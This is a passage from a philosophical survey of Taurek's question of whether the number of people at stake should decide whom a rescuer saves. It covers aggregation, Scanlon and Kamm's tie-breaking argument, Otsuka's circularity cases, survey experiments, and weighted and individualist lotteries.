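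Some writers hold that numbers count only when the difference is large. Cohen's *Don't Count on Taurek* cites John Sanders, who thinks that numbers matter when the difference is "huge" but may not matter with one against five, and Rob Lawlor, who defends that view. The view fits many people's reactions, but its defenders concede Parfit's main point, that losses to separate people can together matter more than one loss. They also have to explain why such losses begin to matter more only somewhere above five.

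Moreno's third reply leads to another problem. It ranks people by the strength of their claims without adding claims together, and such rankings can go in a circle. Cohen discusses an example of Otsuka's in which four people have lost the use of all their limbs and a doctor has three pills. One pill would restore both arms to A, B or C, and more pills would not help them further. Susan would recover one arm with the first pill, the other arm with the second and a leg with the third. Suppose the doctor plans to give Susan all three. Moving one pill to A would cost Susan a leg and give A two arms, so A has the stronger claim to it. Moving a second pill to B would cost Susan one arm and give B two, and the same is true of the last pill and C. So A, B and C should get one pill each. But Susan would then lose the chance to recover three limbs, while each of the others recovers only two. If it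 is irrelevant that there are three of them, Susan has the strongest claim, and the doctor should return to the original plan of giving her all the pills.

Kirsten Meyer tried to avoid the circularity by denying that anyone's claim is stronger when all the patients are equally badly off and all the losses are serious. Cohen replies with an example in which two Star Trek characters are falling toward lava and one would suffer far more than the other. Both losses are serious, yet it seems clear whom to save. The example is a bigger problem for skeptics like Moreno, who give priority to the strongest claim, than for Taurek, who says he is not arguing that one ought to spare a person just because that person's pain is greater. Cohen thinks a revised version also works against Taurek.

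### Headaches against a life

Adding up harms also has a drawback, because a harm that is tiny for each person can outweigh a death if enough people suffer it. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, describe the standard method in health policy, which multiplies the severity of a condition by the number of people it affects. If a death counts as much as a million mild migraines, then a million and one mild migraines outweigh a death. Giving a death more weight only raises the number of migraines needed to outweigh it. In the same way, enough late passengers could outweigh the life of the unconscious man on the track. Yet numbers do seem to matter in some choices between small benefits. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* gives the example of building a playground in one of two parks, where it surely matters how many children would use each.

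People who add up harms can try to avoid this result. They might say that pains below some threshold are bad for the sufferer but do not make the outcome worse, however many people have them. This does not help with pains just above the threshold. They might say that agony is infinitely worse than minor pain, but Parfit observes that, for the pains Taurek has in mind, a person would prefer the agony to a thousand of the minor ones. Or they might cap how bad any number of headaches can be. Each new headache would then matter less because other people already had one, which would be hard to justify to the latest sufferer.

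They can also accept the result. Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, point out that societies regularly risk people's lives for fairly trivial gains, such as by permitting production methods that raise cancer risks for people living near factories. This makes the result seem less objectionable, though imposing a small risk on many people is not obviously equivalent to letting one particular man die to keep a train on time.

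### Adding some losses and not others

Taurek calls his refusal to add up different people's losses a natural extension of how most people treat a great loss to one person and smaller losses to many. Parfit thinks most people may simply want to help whoever would be worst off. To separate the two explanations, he asks whether we should save one person who has arthritis from going blind, instead of saving any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Anyone we didn't help would end up with both conditions, so the one person would be no worse off than the others. Those who say no are willing to add up the smaller losses, so their earlier judgments came from concern for the worst off.

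Some people will still side with the one, and Parfit has a harder case for them. Yesterday many people were in agony, while another person, Z, had a minor pain. Today we can spare Z a day of agony or spare each of the others a day of minor pain. Anyone we don't help will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain, so Z would be no worse off without our help than each of the others would be. Someone who would help Z however many others there were might have to agree with Taurek that pains in different lives do not add up. But Parfit offers the alternative that the urgency of a person's claim does not always match the badness of an outcome. The many minor pains could be the worse outcome, and Z's claim could still come first. This view lets the numbers count when the harms are equal, so we should help a million people instead of one.

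Alex Voorhoeve developed the best-known partially aggregative theory. As Kneer and Viehoff explain it, a person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they are to begin with. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The rescuer adds up the claims that count, giving stronger ones more weight, and chooses the option with the larger total.

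Such theories fit the familiar cases but can give strange results when people in the same group face different harms. In Patrick Tomlin's example, group A has one dying person, group B has ten people facing severe impairments, and B wins narrowly. Then one person with a mild impairment joins A and a billion such people join B. The billion people's claims do not count because they compete with a death. The mildly impaired person's claim in A does count because it competes only with severe impairments, and it can tip the choice to A. Later versions of the theory avoid this, but they are more complicated and have surprising results of their own.

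Someone can also believe that more deaths are worse and still deny that anyone must always prevent the larger number. Curran makes this point against longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and Moreno credits Karri Heikkinen with making it too.

That leaves open how people should choose when they are free to do nothing. In *Correspondence*, a reply to the legal philosopher Charles Fried, Parfit (1979) imagines a person who could save either one stranger or five, with the same heroic sacrifice in either case. Nobody could criticize this person for saving no one. Fried inferred that nobody could criticize the choice of whom to save either, but Parfit shows that this does not follow. If the same heroic sacrifice could save either Fried's life or his umbrella, a person who chose the umbrella would be open to criticism. So might a person who saved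 one stranger instead of five for no reason. Similarly, a donor might have no duty to give but still have to explain giving where the money would save fewer people.

### What people judge in experiments

All sides appeal to what seems obvious, so what most people think matters. Kelman and Kreps asked subjects about versions of two problems. In one, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from several people onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. The subjects rejected Taurek's claim that the number of victims is irrelevant. In related experiments about saving more or fewer people without killing anyone, subjects thought it plainly permissible to choose based on the numbers, often desirable, and rarely completely mandatory.

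That counts against Taurek's view, but it doesn't quite support a strict duty to save the five. If most subjects see saving more people as often desirable but rarely mandatory, they probably think that more deaths are worse, but their view is closer to the milder skepticism of Anscombe and Munoz-Dardé.

More recently, Kneer and Viehoff ran three online experiments with Americans. They tested unequal harms and near-ties, and did not ask about five deaths against one. In the first, they analyzed answers from 77 of the 127 people they recruited. Participants imagined a hospital manager who could open an operating room either for ten patients a quarter with deadly appendicitis or for a larger number with a milder condition. They either gave the number of milder cases that would justify the second option or answered that no number would. "No number" was the answer of 94% when the milder condition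 was a nearly harmless cyst on the hand, 82% when it was chronic knee damage, and 68% when it was a growth that causes constant, often severe headaches.

Participants also compared the milder conditions with each other. Over all six comparisons, 58% gave a number in some cases and refused in others, 39% always refused, and only 3% never refused. Very few people seem willing to add up harms in every case. The exact percentages may partly reflect the question format, because "no number" was a ready-made answer, while giving a number meant working one out. Several earlier studies found that only about a third of people refused to trade, and another found that over half did. Some of those studies asked how many cures would bring the same benefit, which is a question about outcomes rather than about what somebody should do.

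The second experiment, with 109 people, came closer to the drug case. Sally can save only one of two women dying of snakebite, and if she saves one of them, she can also cure that woman's husband of a headache. When his headache was mild and would pass within half an hour, 55% said Sally should flip a coin. When he would otherwise have a mild headache about once a week for the rest of his life, only 22% wanted a coin flip, and 67% wanted Sally to save his wife and cure him. So people let a large enough extra benefit break a tie between two lives. A third life is a far larger benefit than either cure, so it would be surprising if the same people ignored it.

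The third experiment bears on Taurek's claim that a stranger may do whatever David may do. Of 138 participants, 66% said that a hospital should save one patient with a head injury rather than any number of severed fingers. When asked how much they themselves would have to sacrifice to save someone from a burning building, 41% of this group set the limit below the loss of one finger. They think they may keep a finger rather than save a stranger's life, but that a hospital manager may not make that choice on behalf of others. These two judgments are inconsistent with Taurek's claim, but Parfit's reply predicts them. The comparison is not exact, because a hospital manager has professional duties that a passing stranger lacks.

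Kneer and Viehoff acknowledge that a survey can neither prove nor disprove a claim about the correct moral view. It can, however, show whether a judgment that philosophers treat as common sense is in fact common. Kahane, in *The Armchair and the Trolley*, argues that such evidence has a proper place in ethics because theorists who reason from their own intuitions already rely on assumptions about psychology. Philosophers also cannot simply claim to be better judges, since ethicists' intuitions appeared no more reliable than anyone else's in some studies. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the use of thought experiments against those studies.

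The way researchers present the cases can also change people's judgments. People who see the two trolley problems separately mostly approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man. When Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) presented the problems side by side, participants tended to favor acting in both or in neither. Kelman and Kreps found a similar shift, mostly toward acting in neither. They also doubt that subjects fully believe what the stories stipulate, such as that a man's body will certainly stop a trolley.

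Parfit and John Broome have both questioned whether anyone's intuitions about very large numbers are reliable. If they are right, the conviction that no number of headaches could outweigh a death is much weaker evidence, because nobody can picture a billion headaches. The car accident example is less vulnerable to this objection, because people can judge that ten thousand deaths are worse than one without picturing them accurately.

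## Saving the greater number without adding lives together

Parfit would save the five because together they lose more than David does. Many philosophers agree that the owner must save the five but want to avoid adding losses together, because anyone who does so has to explain why enough headaches would not outweigh a death. They look for a reason to save the larger group that a single member could give on her own behalf.

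### Who may object

The best-known attempt is in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon, a contractualist, holds that an action is wrong when someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Only individuals may object to a principle, and only for reasons of their own, such as how much it would burden them or whether it would treat them unfairly.

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, points out that this rule excludes adding in two ways. Nobody can say "save me, because then more people will live", since that is not a complaint about how the principle treats the speaker. Nor can anyone combine several people's objections to outweigh a stronger one. In the railway case, the objection on behalf of the unconscious man on the track is that he would die, and each passenger objects to being late. No passenger's objection is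 nearly as strong as his, and the passengers have no further objection as a group.

The rule causes trouble in the drug case. David can object to a principle that requires saving the five, because he would die. Each of the five can say exactly the same about a principle that permits saving David. If we compare their objections one against one, which philosophers call pairwise comparison, we get a tie, and Taurek seems to be right. Scanlon knew that this was a weak point. Zhang quotes his later admission that the part of the book on aggregation struck him as the "least satisfactory". (Small chances of harm raise a separate problem for contractualists.)

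### The extra patient

Scanlon borrowed much of his answer from Kamm. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, examines that answer using a case with three patients. Alan needs all of the available medicine, while Bob and Christine each need half.

1. Suppose that only Alan is ill. The rescuer must save him.
2. Bob falls ill too. His claim balances Alan's, so the rescuer may save either man.
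3. Christine falls ill, and the rescuer can save her along with Bob. If the rescuer may still choose either side, the choice is exactly what it was before Christine fell ill.
4. Christine can object to this. Bob's illness changed what the rescuer had to do, and hers did not, although her life matters as much as his.
5. Christine could therefore reasonably reject any principle that leaves the choice open. The rescuer must save her and Bob.

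This is the tie-breaking argument, and it works for groups of any size. The Pomona College notes pair people off on numbered lines, with Alan on one side and Bob and Christine on the other. Alan faces Bob on the first line, and neither wins. Christine faces nobody on the second line, so she wins, and once the rescuer has reached her, Bob faces nobody either. If David is on one side and five people are on the other, David's side has nobody left after the first line. The rescuer never compares one person with two.

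Doggett gives a reason to doubt Christine's complaint. He argues that she does make a difference on Taurek's view, because the rescuer may now save her and must do so if Bob gets the medicine. He compares her with a fourth patient, Diane, whom the rescuer could save along with Bob and Christine. On Kamm and Scanlon's own view, the rescuer must help the larger group with or without Diane. Nobody concludes that Diane counts for nothing, because the rescuer now has to save her as well. If that change is enough to show that Diane counts, the similar change in Christine's case should be enough to show that she does too.

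Kamm and Scanlon would be assuming their conclusion if they replied that Christine makes the wrong difference because her illness ought to decide which side gets the medicine. A rescuer could also take account of her by holding a lottery that favors the larger group, and her complaint alone does not rule that out.

### One claim or two

Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that the argument combines claims after all. Bob's claim alone would only tie with Alan's, and so would Christine's. Alan's claim loses only to the two together, so the principle seems to give weight to a group, which Scanlon's rule forbids.

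Kamm denies this. In a passage quoted in Liao's *Who Is Afraid of Numbers?* (2008), she argues that only a person "who is not balanced out" has a complaint. Alan and Bob balance each other, so only Christine can complain, and Bob merely benefits when she succeeds. But Alan could just as well balance Christine, which would leave Bob with the complaint. Bob and Christine can each win only if the other is there to balance Alan, which is very close to Otsuka's point.

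Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, revisited the dispute and asked what balancing and tie-breaking mean for someone who has to decide. Doggett thinks everything depends on this, because nobody literally puts patients on a scale. Balancing might be a procedure in which the rescuer sets Alan against Bob, puts both aside and then notices Christine. But a rescuer who already knows there are two people on one side and one on the other doesn't need this procedure. Doggett compares it to a rigged ballot, since the larger group always wins.

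Rahul Kumar suggested in 2001 that the reasons to save Alan and Bob neutralize each other, leaving Christine's claim unopposed. If this worked, it would answer Otsuka, because a single claim would then decide whom to save. But if the two reasons always neutralized each other, a rescuer who could save only Alan or Bob would have no reason to save either. So they must neutralize each other only when Christine is there too, and Doggett can't see how her falling ill could remove the reason to save Bob.

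The natural reading is that the reasons to save Bob and Christine combine into one that is stronger than the reason to save Alan. This explains why we should save the two, but Otsuka objected to combining reasons in this way. Someone who accepts combining them may still refuse to add headaches together, but can no longer claim to compare people only one at a time.

### When the extra claim is small

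If extra claims break ties, it matters how large they have to be. In Doggett's example, Fred and George are dying and a rescuer can save only one. George needs slightly less medicine than Fred, and the leftover medicine would save Helga's finger. Doggett and Kamm agree that the rescuer may still save Fred. Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to take away Fred's chance of living for so small a gain.

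Doggett asks why the same reasoning does not stop Christine's loss from settling the choice against Alan. Somebody will die whether the rescuer picks Fred or George, but Helga will lose her finger only if the rescuer picks Fred, so her loss is the one left over, just as Christine's was. If she stood to lose her legs instead, most people would say that the rescuer must save George and help her. Doggett suspects that we call a loss "big enough" to break the tie only once we have decided that it should settle the choice. If so, the size of the loss does not explain why legs would break the tie and a finger would not.

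On Taurek's view, no extra claim ever breaks a tie between lives, so the finger poses no problem. Doggett takes this as evidence for the view and thinks the rescuer may save the smaller group. That gives a lot of weight to one intuition about a finger. In Kneer and Viehoff's snakebite experiment, most people let a lifetime of weekly mild headaches decide between two lives, so they might well let Helga's finger decide too. Anyone willing to do that can keep the duty to save Bob and Christine and give up Kamm's verdict about Fred.

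### Majorities and vetoes

Christine's complaint rests on Kamm's idea that equal treatment requires each person's preference to make a difference. Muñoz tests this idea by going back to majority rule and to unanimity rule, which Taurek's view resembles. Both rules are anonymous, but only majority rule is what voting theory calls responsive, meaning that if two options are tied and one voter switches to one of them, that option wins. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May included anonymity and responsiveness among his axioms for majority rule.

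Suppose four people are choosing between the Alps and the beach, and one of them changes sides.

| Votes before and after the switch | Majority rule | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2–2 becomes 3–1 | A tie becomes a win | Still a tie |
| 4–0 becomes 3–1 | Still a win | A win becomes a tie |

Only majority rule lets one vote break this tie, but under unanimity rule one vote can create a tie, because every voter has a veto. Muñoz asks why breaking ties should matter more than creating them.

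A rule that requires a two-thirds majority is not responsive either. If two of five voters want the Alps and three want the beach, neither option wins, and neither wins if one voter switches from the beach to the Alps. Few people would say this rule treats voters unequally. Muñoz concludes that equality requires anonymity but not responsiveness, so "each counts for one" supports neither Parfit nor Taurek.

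This removes one argument for saving the larger group but doesn't make Taurek's view more attractive. A club that lets any member block any plan treats its members equally but may still be badly run. Muñoz himself finds Taurek's view "extreme, bordering on incredible". He conjectures that no argument from premises both sides accept will settle whether numbers count.

Henning takes the comparison with voting literally in *Numbers without aggregation* (2023). He thinks the people in danger have a claim to a say in the rescue, and that the rescuer should do what they would decide if each had an equal vote. If they all vote for their own survival, the larger group wins, and the rescuer has not added up anyone's interests. Muñoz replies that Henning calls it plausible that individual votes should be decisive but gives no argument, so a skeptic can ask for a veto instead. People may also vote against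 their own interests, as Kamm noticed. If Bob would rather Alan lived, the vote is two to one for saving Alan and letting Bob and Christine die, and Christine could fairly ask why she should die because Bob is generous.

### Equal, or only on a par

Iwao Hirose tried to avoid Otsuka's objection by comparing outcomes instead of claims. He used Kamm's argument that two deaths are worse than one. In one step of the argument an extra person dies, and in the next, one person takes another's place. Neither step requires adding two people's losses together.

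Taurek has to say that saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Bob alone but no better than saving Alan, even though he thinks saving Alan is neither better nor worse than saving Bob. This sounds inconsistent, because if Fred and Gerald are the same height and Helen is taller than Fred, she must be taller than Gerald.

Muñoz replies that the rescues are on a par, rather than equal in the way that heights are. He borrows the idea of parity from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par when we can compare them, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. They may remain on a par even if one of them improves. On this account, saving Alan is on a par with saving Bob, and also with saving both Bob and Christine. Muñoz argues that Christine's survival should matter when the rescuer could save either Bob alone or both of them, because her death would then be a sheer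 loss. It should not matter in the comparison with saving Alan, because her death would then be part of a trade in which Alan lives.

Philosophers other than Taurek also need an idea like parity. Muñoz notes that Parfit later wrote of "imprecise truths" about how strong our reasons are to help different strangers, and that Kamm makes a similar point. But a large enough difference can settle a choice between things that are on a par. Saving Ian's arm is on a par with saving Japa's, and saving Karl's life is better than either. Taurek's opponents can say that an extra life is a large difference too. Two careers may stay on a par when one of them raises its pay slightly, but they would hardly do so if the raise were large enough. Taurek needs saving Alan to stay on a par with saving the other side, however many people are added to that side. Parity makes this claim consistent but doesn't give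 us a reason to believe it.

Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* (2004), looks elsewhere for an inconsistency. Suppose the drug can save any one of Alan, Bob and Christine. The rescuer is about to treat Alan when she finds an herb that makes the drug strong enough to save any two of them. A skeptic should now say that she must save two people, and that any two will do. She then learns that she can no longer save Alan together with anyone else, so the only pair left is Bob and Christine.

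Usually, when a person must do one of several things and only one remains possible, the person must do that one. For example, a cardholder who has agreed to pay either the balance by the end of the month or interest on it has to pay the interest if they can't pay the balance. By the same reasoning, the rescuer would have to save Bob and Christine instead of Alan, and the skeptic would have accepted a duty to save the larger group.

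Otsuka thinks the skeptic can answer this argument. Saving Alan alone was wrong only because the rescuer could have saved somebody else with him, so the objection disappears once that is impossible. The skeptic must give up a plausible principle of rational choice, that if one option is preferable to another, it stays preferable when other options are removed. But that seems a minor concession, because the skeptic can explain exactly why the removed options mattered.

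### Verdicts that go in a circle

Otsuka thinks his example of the three pills does more damage. The doctor in it refuses to combine different people's claims, always helps whoever stands to lose more, and ends up back at the first plan. Cohen rebuilt the example to answer Kirsten Meyer, making every harm serious and every difference between harms significant. Four people will each suffer terribly unless they get some of the three pills. One pill almost cures A, B or C, and a fourth person, Secura, improves with each pill she takes. If suffering of 10 is what each would face without help, the plans are:

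| Plan | Suffering of A, B and C | Suffering of Secura | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pill each for A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 13 |
| One each for A and B, one for Secura | 1, 1, 10 | 5 | 17 |
| One for A, two for Secura | 1, 10, 10 | 1 | 22 |
| All three for Secura | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 30 |

If the doctor starts by planning to give Secura all three pills, moving one to A, B or C spares that person 9 units of suffering and adds only 1, 4 or 5 to Secura's. But once all three have moved, Secura suffers 10 units more than under the original plan. That is more than the 9 units each of the others is spared, so a doctor who ignores how many people are on the other side should switch back. Someone who adds suffering together would compare a total of 13 after the move with 30 under the original plan, and leave the pills with A, B and C.

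Scanlon's view may lead to the same circle. Otsuka notes that Scanlon is tempted by the view that several serious harms should not outweigh a single harm that is clearly worse. If Scanlon accepts it, he cannot avoid the circle by appealing to tie-breaking, because Secura's claim is stronger than each of the others and so there is no tie. Cohen thinks that people who favor a lottery weighted toward the larger group can avoid the circle by giving all four patients a chance of treatment, instead of preferring the plan that gives Secura everything. He argues that Taurek cannot do this, because Taurek treats the presence of the extra patients as irrelevant.

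Taurek can also escape the circle by denying that a rescuer must help whoever stands to lose more. Otsuka thinks that this denial is even harder to believe than the original skepticism, and that worries about adding do nothing to support it. So the circle shows how much else Taurek has to reject to be consistent, not that he contradicts himself.

People who add harms together can also have circular preferences. Otsuka imagines 26 buttons, labeled *a* to *z*. Pressing *a* spares one person an afternoon of excruciating pain. Each later button spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain, so *z* spares about 34 million people an afternoon of the mildest pain there is. Most people would prefer each button to the one before it, but they would also prefer *a* to *z*.

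Otsuka suspects that the long chain of tiny steps misleads us, as it does in the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. People who add harms together could deny that it is always better to spare twice as many people a slightly milder pain, without giving up much of their view. The pill example, by contrast, has only a few steps, all large. Cohen mentions a less comfortable possibility, defended by Tim Willenken, that commonsense morality itself ranks options in a circle and that we should accept this. If Willenken is right, the circle hardly counts against the skeptics, and Cohen says that his conclusion depends on Willenken being wrong.

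### Spreading the good more evenly

Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argued in 2006 that equality itself is a reason to save the larger group. Muñoz describes their example, in which an officer can get armor to only one of two outposts under fire. One outpost has one soldier, the other has five, and any soldier without armor will die. If there were enough armor, the officer would have to give it to all six. Since there is not, they say, the officer should come as close as possible to an equal distribution by giving it to the five.

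Whether five is closer to equality than one depends on how we measure it. Write 1 for a soldier who gets armor and 0 for one who does not. The choice is between (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Economists often use the Gini index, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person out of many has everything. If each person gets either one unit or nothing, the index equals the proportion of people who get nothing:

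- saving the one soldier gives a Gini index of 5/6, or about 0.83
- saving the five gives a Gini index of 1/6, or about 0.17

By the Gini index, saving the five is far more equal. But the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36 in both cases. A measure of Larry Temkin's, which adds up the differences between each pair of people, is also the same for both, since each distribution has five unequal pairs. The Gini index differs because it divides these differences by the average amount people have, which is five times as high when five soldiers get armor.

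The result therefore depends largely on which measure of inequality we choose, and also on what we apply it to. If we apply the Gini index to deaths instead of armor, the results reverse. Five deaths among six soldiers give 1/6 and one death gives 5/6, so saving the one would count as more equal. Someone who wants to save the five can reasonably reply that the officer is handing out armor, not deaths, but this requires us to decide that benefits are what matters before we can use the index.

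Giving nobody any armor would also achieve perfect equality. Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman answer that equality has no separate value here and only limits how the officer may carry out a duty to rescue. Muñoz thinks this shows that they are really relying on a duty to spread scarce goods widely. A utilitarian who is indifferent between giving double benefits to half the group and single benefits to everyone rejects that duty but still counts each person equally. Taurek can reject it too.

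The argument is more promising when it starts from fairness, which Taurek already cares about. He would flip a coin because it gives everyone an equal chance. But fairness may also concern what people end up with. With one person on each side, the outcome is equally unfair whoever wins, so only the chances matter. With one person against a hundred, inequality as measured by the Gini index is about 0.99 if the one gets the drug and about 0.01 if the hundred do. With 100 people against 101, it is about 0.5 either way, and a coin flip again looks fair. This matches the common feeling that coin flips become harder to defend as the groups become more unequal in size. Taurek could still insist that only chances matter, but he would need a reason for ignoring the outcome.

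### What the rescuer gives up

Zhang agrees with critics that the tie-breaking argument fails, and he adds another objection. If Christine's complaint is only that she made no difference, it should be equally strong whether she is one of two people or one of a billion. Yet most people think that leaving a billion people to die to save one would wrong each of them far more seriously than leaving two to die.

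Zhang starts by separating what justifies a principle from what a rescuer following it should consider. He keeps Scanlon's rule that only individuals' own reasons matter to justification. But individuals might have their own reasons to want a principle under which rescuers consider numbers, so Scanlon's rule does not exclude such a principle in advance.

He finds these reasons in equal consideration. Suppose a government would spend a certain sum to save Alan's life but only half as much to save Bob's, though their lives differ in no relevant way. Bob could complain that the government values his life less. In the rescue, Zhang argues, a rescuer who saves Alan lets two people die. If Bob's life is just as important, saving him would also justify letting two people die. But the rescuer can save Bob while letting only one person die, so the reason to save him must be even stronger. Bob and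 Christine can therefore each ask why the rescuer would let two people die to save Alan but is no more willing to let one die to save them.

The complaint gets stronger as the group gets larger. If Bob is one of a million, a rescuer who saves Alan gives up a million lives for him but won't give up one for Bob. This also gives Zhang an answer to Anscombe, who asked which patient the doctor wrongs by saving the smaller number. He thinks the doctor wrongs every member of the larger group, because each of them can complain about how little the doctor was willing to give up for them. Someone who saves the many simply because more deaths are worse will find it harder to explain why any particular person could feel wronged.

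Zhang extends the argument to unequal harms. If a rescuer saves one life instead of preventing a vast number of cases of paraplegia, each person left paralyzed can complain that letting so many people be paralyzed is out of proportion to the difference between their loss and a death. People with headaches have no such complaint. Zhang compares them to a stamp collector who could buy a rare stamp sooner by hastening his uncle's death. When a life is at stake, the stamp gives him no reason at all to do it, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. Zhang thinks the relief of a headache is likewise no reason to let somebody die.

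This explains why a headache might count for nothing against a life, but not where the line falls between a headache and paralysis. Helga's finger is somewhere in between. Zhang does discuss a similar case of Kamm's, in which a rescuer can either save A, or save B and cure C's sore throat. He says the sore throat does not count, and accepts that the rescuer may still save A however many sore throats could be cured along with saving B.

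Zhang's argument depends on the rescuer giving up more by letting two people die than by letting one die, which Taurek denies. Zhang acknowledges that the argument appeals indirectly to the greater value of saving two lives. It will therefore not persuade anyone who thinks that five deaths are no worse than one. It is better suited to people who already believe that more deaths are worse but doubt that this alone could create a duty, because it gives each member of the larger group a complaint of their own.

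## Lotteries, divided budgets and rules agreed in advance

A rescuer who follows the arguments for saving the five gives David no chance of survival. Some philosophers think a rescuer who cannot save all six people should at least give each of them a chance. They disagree about how large each person's chance should be and how many lives it is worth losing to keep the procedure fair.

### Three ways to choose

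Taurek would flip a coin to decide between David and the five. The owner of the drug could instead hold a lottery weighted by group size, rolling a die with one face for each person and saving David only if his number came up. Or the owner could always save the five.

The average number of survivors is the sum of each group's size multiplied by its chance of rescue. This is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3 for the coin, and 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 5 = 26/6, or about 4.33, for the die.

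| Procedure | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 4.33 |
| Always save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The coin does much worse as the groups become more unequal. With fifty people against one, it saves 25.5 people on average, while the weighted lottery saves about 49 and always saving the larger group saves 50. Compared with always saving the larger group, the weighted lottery never causes more extra deaths on average than there are people in the smaller group, because the smaller group's chance of winning shrinks as the other group grows. If ten people faced certain death on one side and a hundred million on the other, the lottery would cause about ten extra deaths on average. But that average includes a one-in-ten-million chance that the ten win and a hundred million people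 die.

### The same chance for everyone

For Taurek, tossing the coin expresses equal concern. Weyma Lübbe, whose view Moreno adopts, holds that a rescuer should respect each person equally and maximally. Equality alone would allow the owner to throw the drug away, since all six would then have an equal chance of zero. The requirement of maximal respect rules this out. If David's chance is *p*, the five can have a chance of at most 1 − *p*, so the highest chance that all six can share is one half, however many people join the five.

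That is also what most people find hard to accept about the view, and it is why Kamm and Scanlon complain that an extra person on one side makes no difference to what the rescuer does. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, points out that a similar complaint applies to always saving the larger group. Suppose one person is on one side and three are on the other, and a second person joins the first. The rescuer must still save the three, so the second person makes no difference either.

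### A ticket for each person

Under a weighted lottery, each added person changes the odds. If one person is on one side and three are on the other, adding a second person to the smaller side raises its chance of rescue from 1/4 to 2/5. Kamm discussed such lotteries, although her tie-breaking argument supports saving the larger group outright. Ben Saunders defended them in 2009 as a way to respect both fairness and the good of saving more people.

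Jens Timmermann reached nearly the same procedure in 2004 without appealing to the good of saving more people. His "individualist lottery" picks a person rather than a group, and each of the six has a one-in-six chance of winning. If one of the five wins, the owner saves that person and then the other four, since there is enough of the drug for them too. Each of the five has a better chance of surviving than David only because they are also saved if one of the other four wins.

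David could object that he has the same chance of winning as everyone else but a much smaller chance of surviving, and he cares about surviving. Timmermann could answer that the coin flip, in effect, gives David five tickets and each of the others one. Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement is over whether equal concern requires giving people the same number of tickets or the same chance of survival.

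Timmermann thought that his lottery and the weighted one were the same in practice. Adams argues that they can differ when a rescuer discovers more people. In one example, John sees one person on a rock and two on another, and he can swim to only one rock. He holds a lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, and the person on the first rock wins. On the way, he notices a third person on the second rock, so he holds a new lottery with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, and the second rock wins. Then he notices one more person on each rock.

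There are now two people against four, the same proportions as in John's first lottery. If each group only needs a chance in proportion to its size, the first lottery was fair after all, and John must turn around and swim to the first rock. Adding one person to each side has reversed what he must do, even though the two newcomers matter equally. Adams concludes that the weighted lottery fails to treat people with equal respect.

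John could avoid this by holding a new lottery whenever he finds someone who had no ticket in the last one, as Timmermann's version requires. Adams's case is therefore a reason to give chances to individuals instead of groups, but not a reason to reject lotteries altogether. A simpler objection to both versions is that one time in six, the owner lets five people die to save one, and the only benefit of taking that risk is that David had a small chance.

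### How many lives fairness is worth

John Broome thinks that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts of what they need. Since the owner cannot save all six and should not waste the drug, a lottery is second best. It treats people equally by giving them the same chance, although the result is still unfair to those who lose.

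Broome treats this partial fairness as one good among others, which the owner must weigh against the lives a lottery is likely to lose. Flipping a coin between David and the five saves two fewer lives on average than simply saving the five, and he considers that loss too great. With 100 people against 101, the average loss is only half a life, so someone who weighs fairness against lives could well choose the coin.

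This view needs an exchange rate between fairness and lives, and any particular rate looks arbitrary. Taurek would also reject the weighing, because it adds up lives across different people. But people often weigh things without a formula, as courts do when they balance accuracy against delay. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, also argues that numbers and equal chances both matter, so it is wrong to always save the many or to always toss a coin. Lang and Lawlor later defended this pluralism as more plausible than either strict rule. It does seem easier to accept a vague exchange rate than to flip a coin when fifty lives are at stake.

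### Before anyone knows their place

The choice looks different if the six people agree on a rule before any of them falls ill. Suppose they know that one of them will need the whole drug and that each is equally likely to be that person. Each then has a one-in-six chance of being in David's position and a five-in-six chance of being among the five:

- with a coin flip, each person's chance of surviving is 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 1/2 = 1/2
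- with a weighted lottery, it is 1/6 × 1/6 + 5/6 × 5/6 = 26/36, or about 0.72
- with a rule of always saving the five, it is 1/6 × 0 + 5/6 × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83

These are the average numbers of survivors from the table, divided by six. Someone who cares only about her own survival will therefore choose the rule that saves the most lives. She doesn't have to believe that five deaths are worse than one, so even a strict skeptic can accept the rule as a policy. Philosophers say that the rule is best for everyone *ex ante*, judged by each person's prospects beforehand. But it is very bad *ex post*, judged by what people lose in the outcome, for whoever turns out to need the whole drug.

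The six don't have to know nothing about the future. Anyone with less than a one-in-two chance of being the one who needs the whole drug will do better under a rule of always saving the five than under either lottery. If the chance is higher than one in two, the coin toss is the best of the three options, so the argument fails for people who already expect to be in the smaller group.

### The captain and the southerners

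Taurek himself used this argument to deal with a case that seems embarrassing for him. A volcano is erupting on an island, with a large crowd waiting at the north end and a handful of people at the southern tip. The captain of the only Coast Guard ship in the area, persuaded by Taurek's argument, flips a coin and heads south, which outrages the press.

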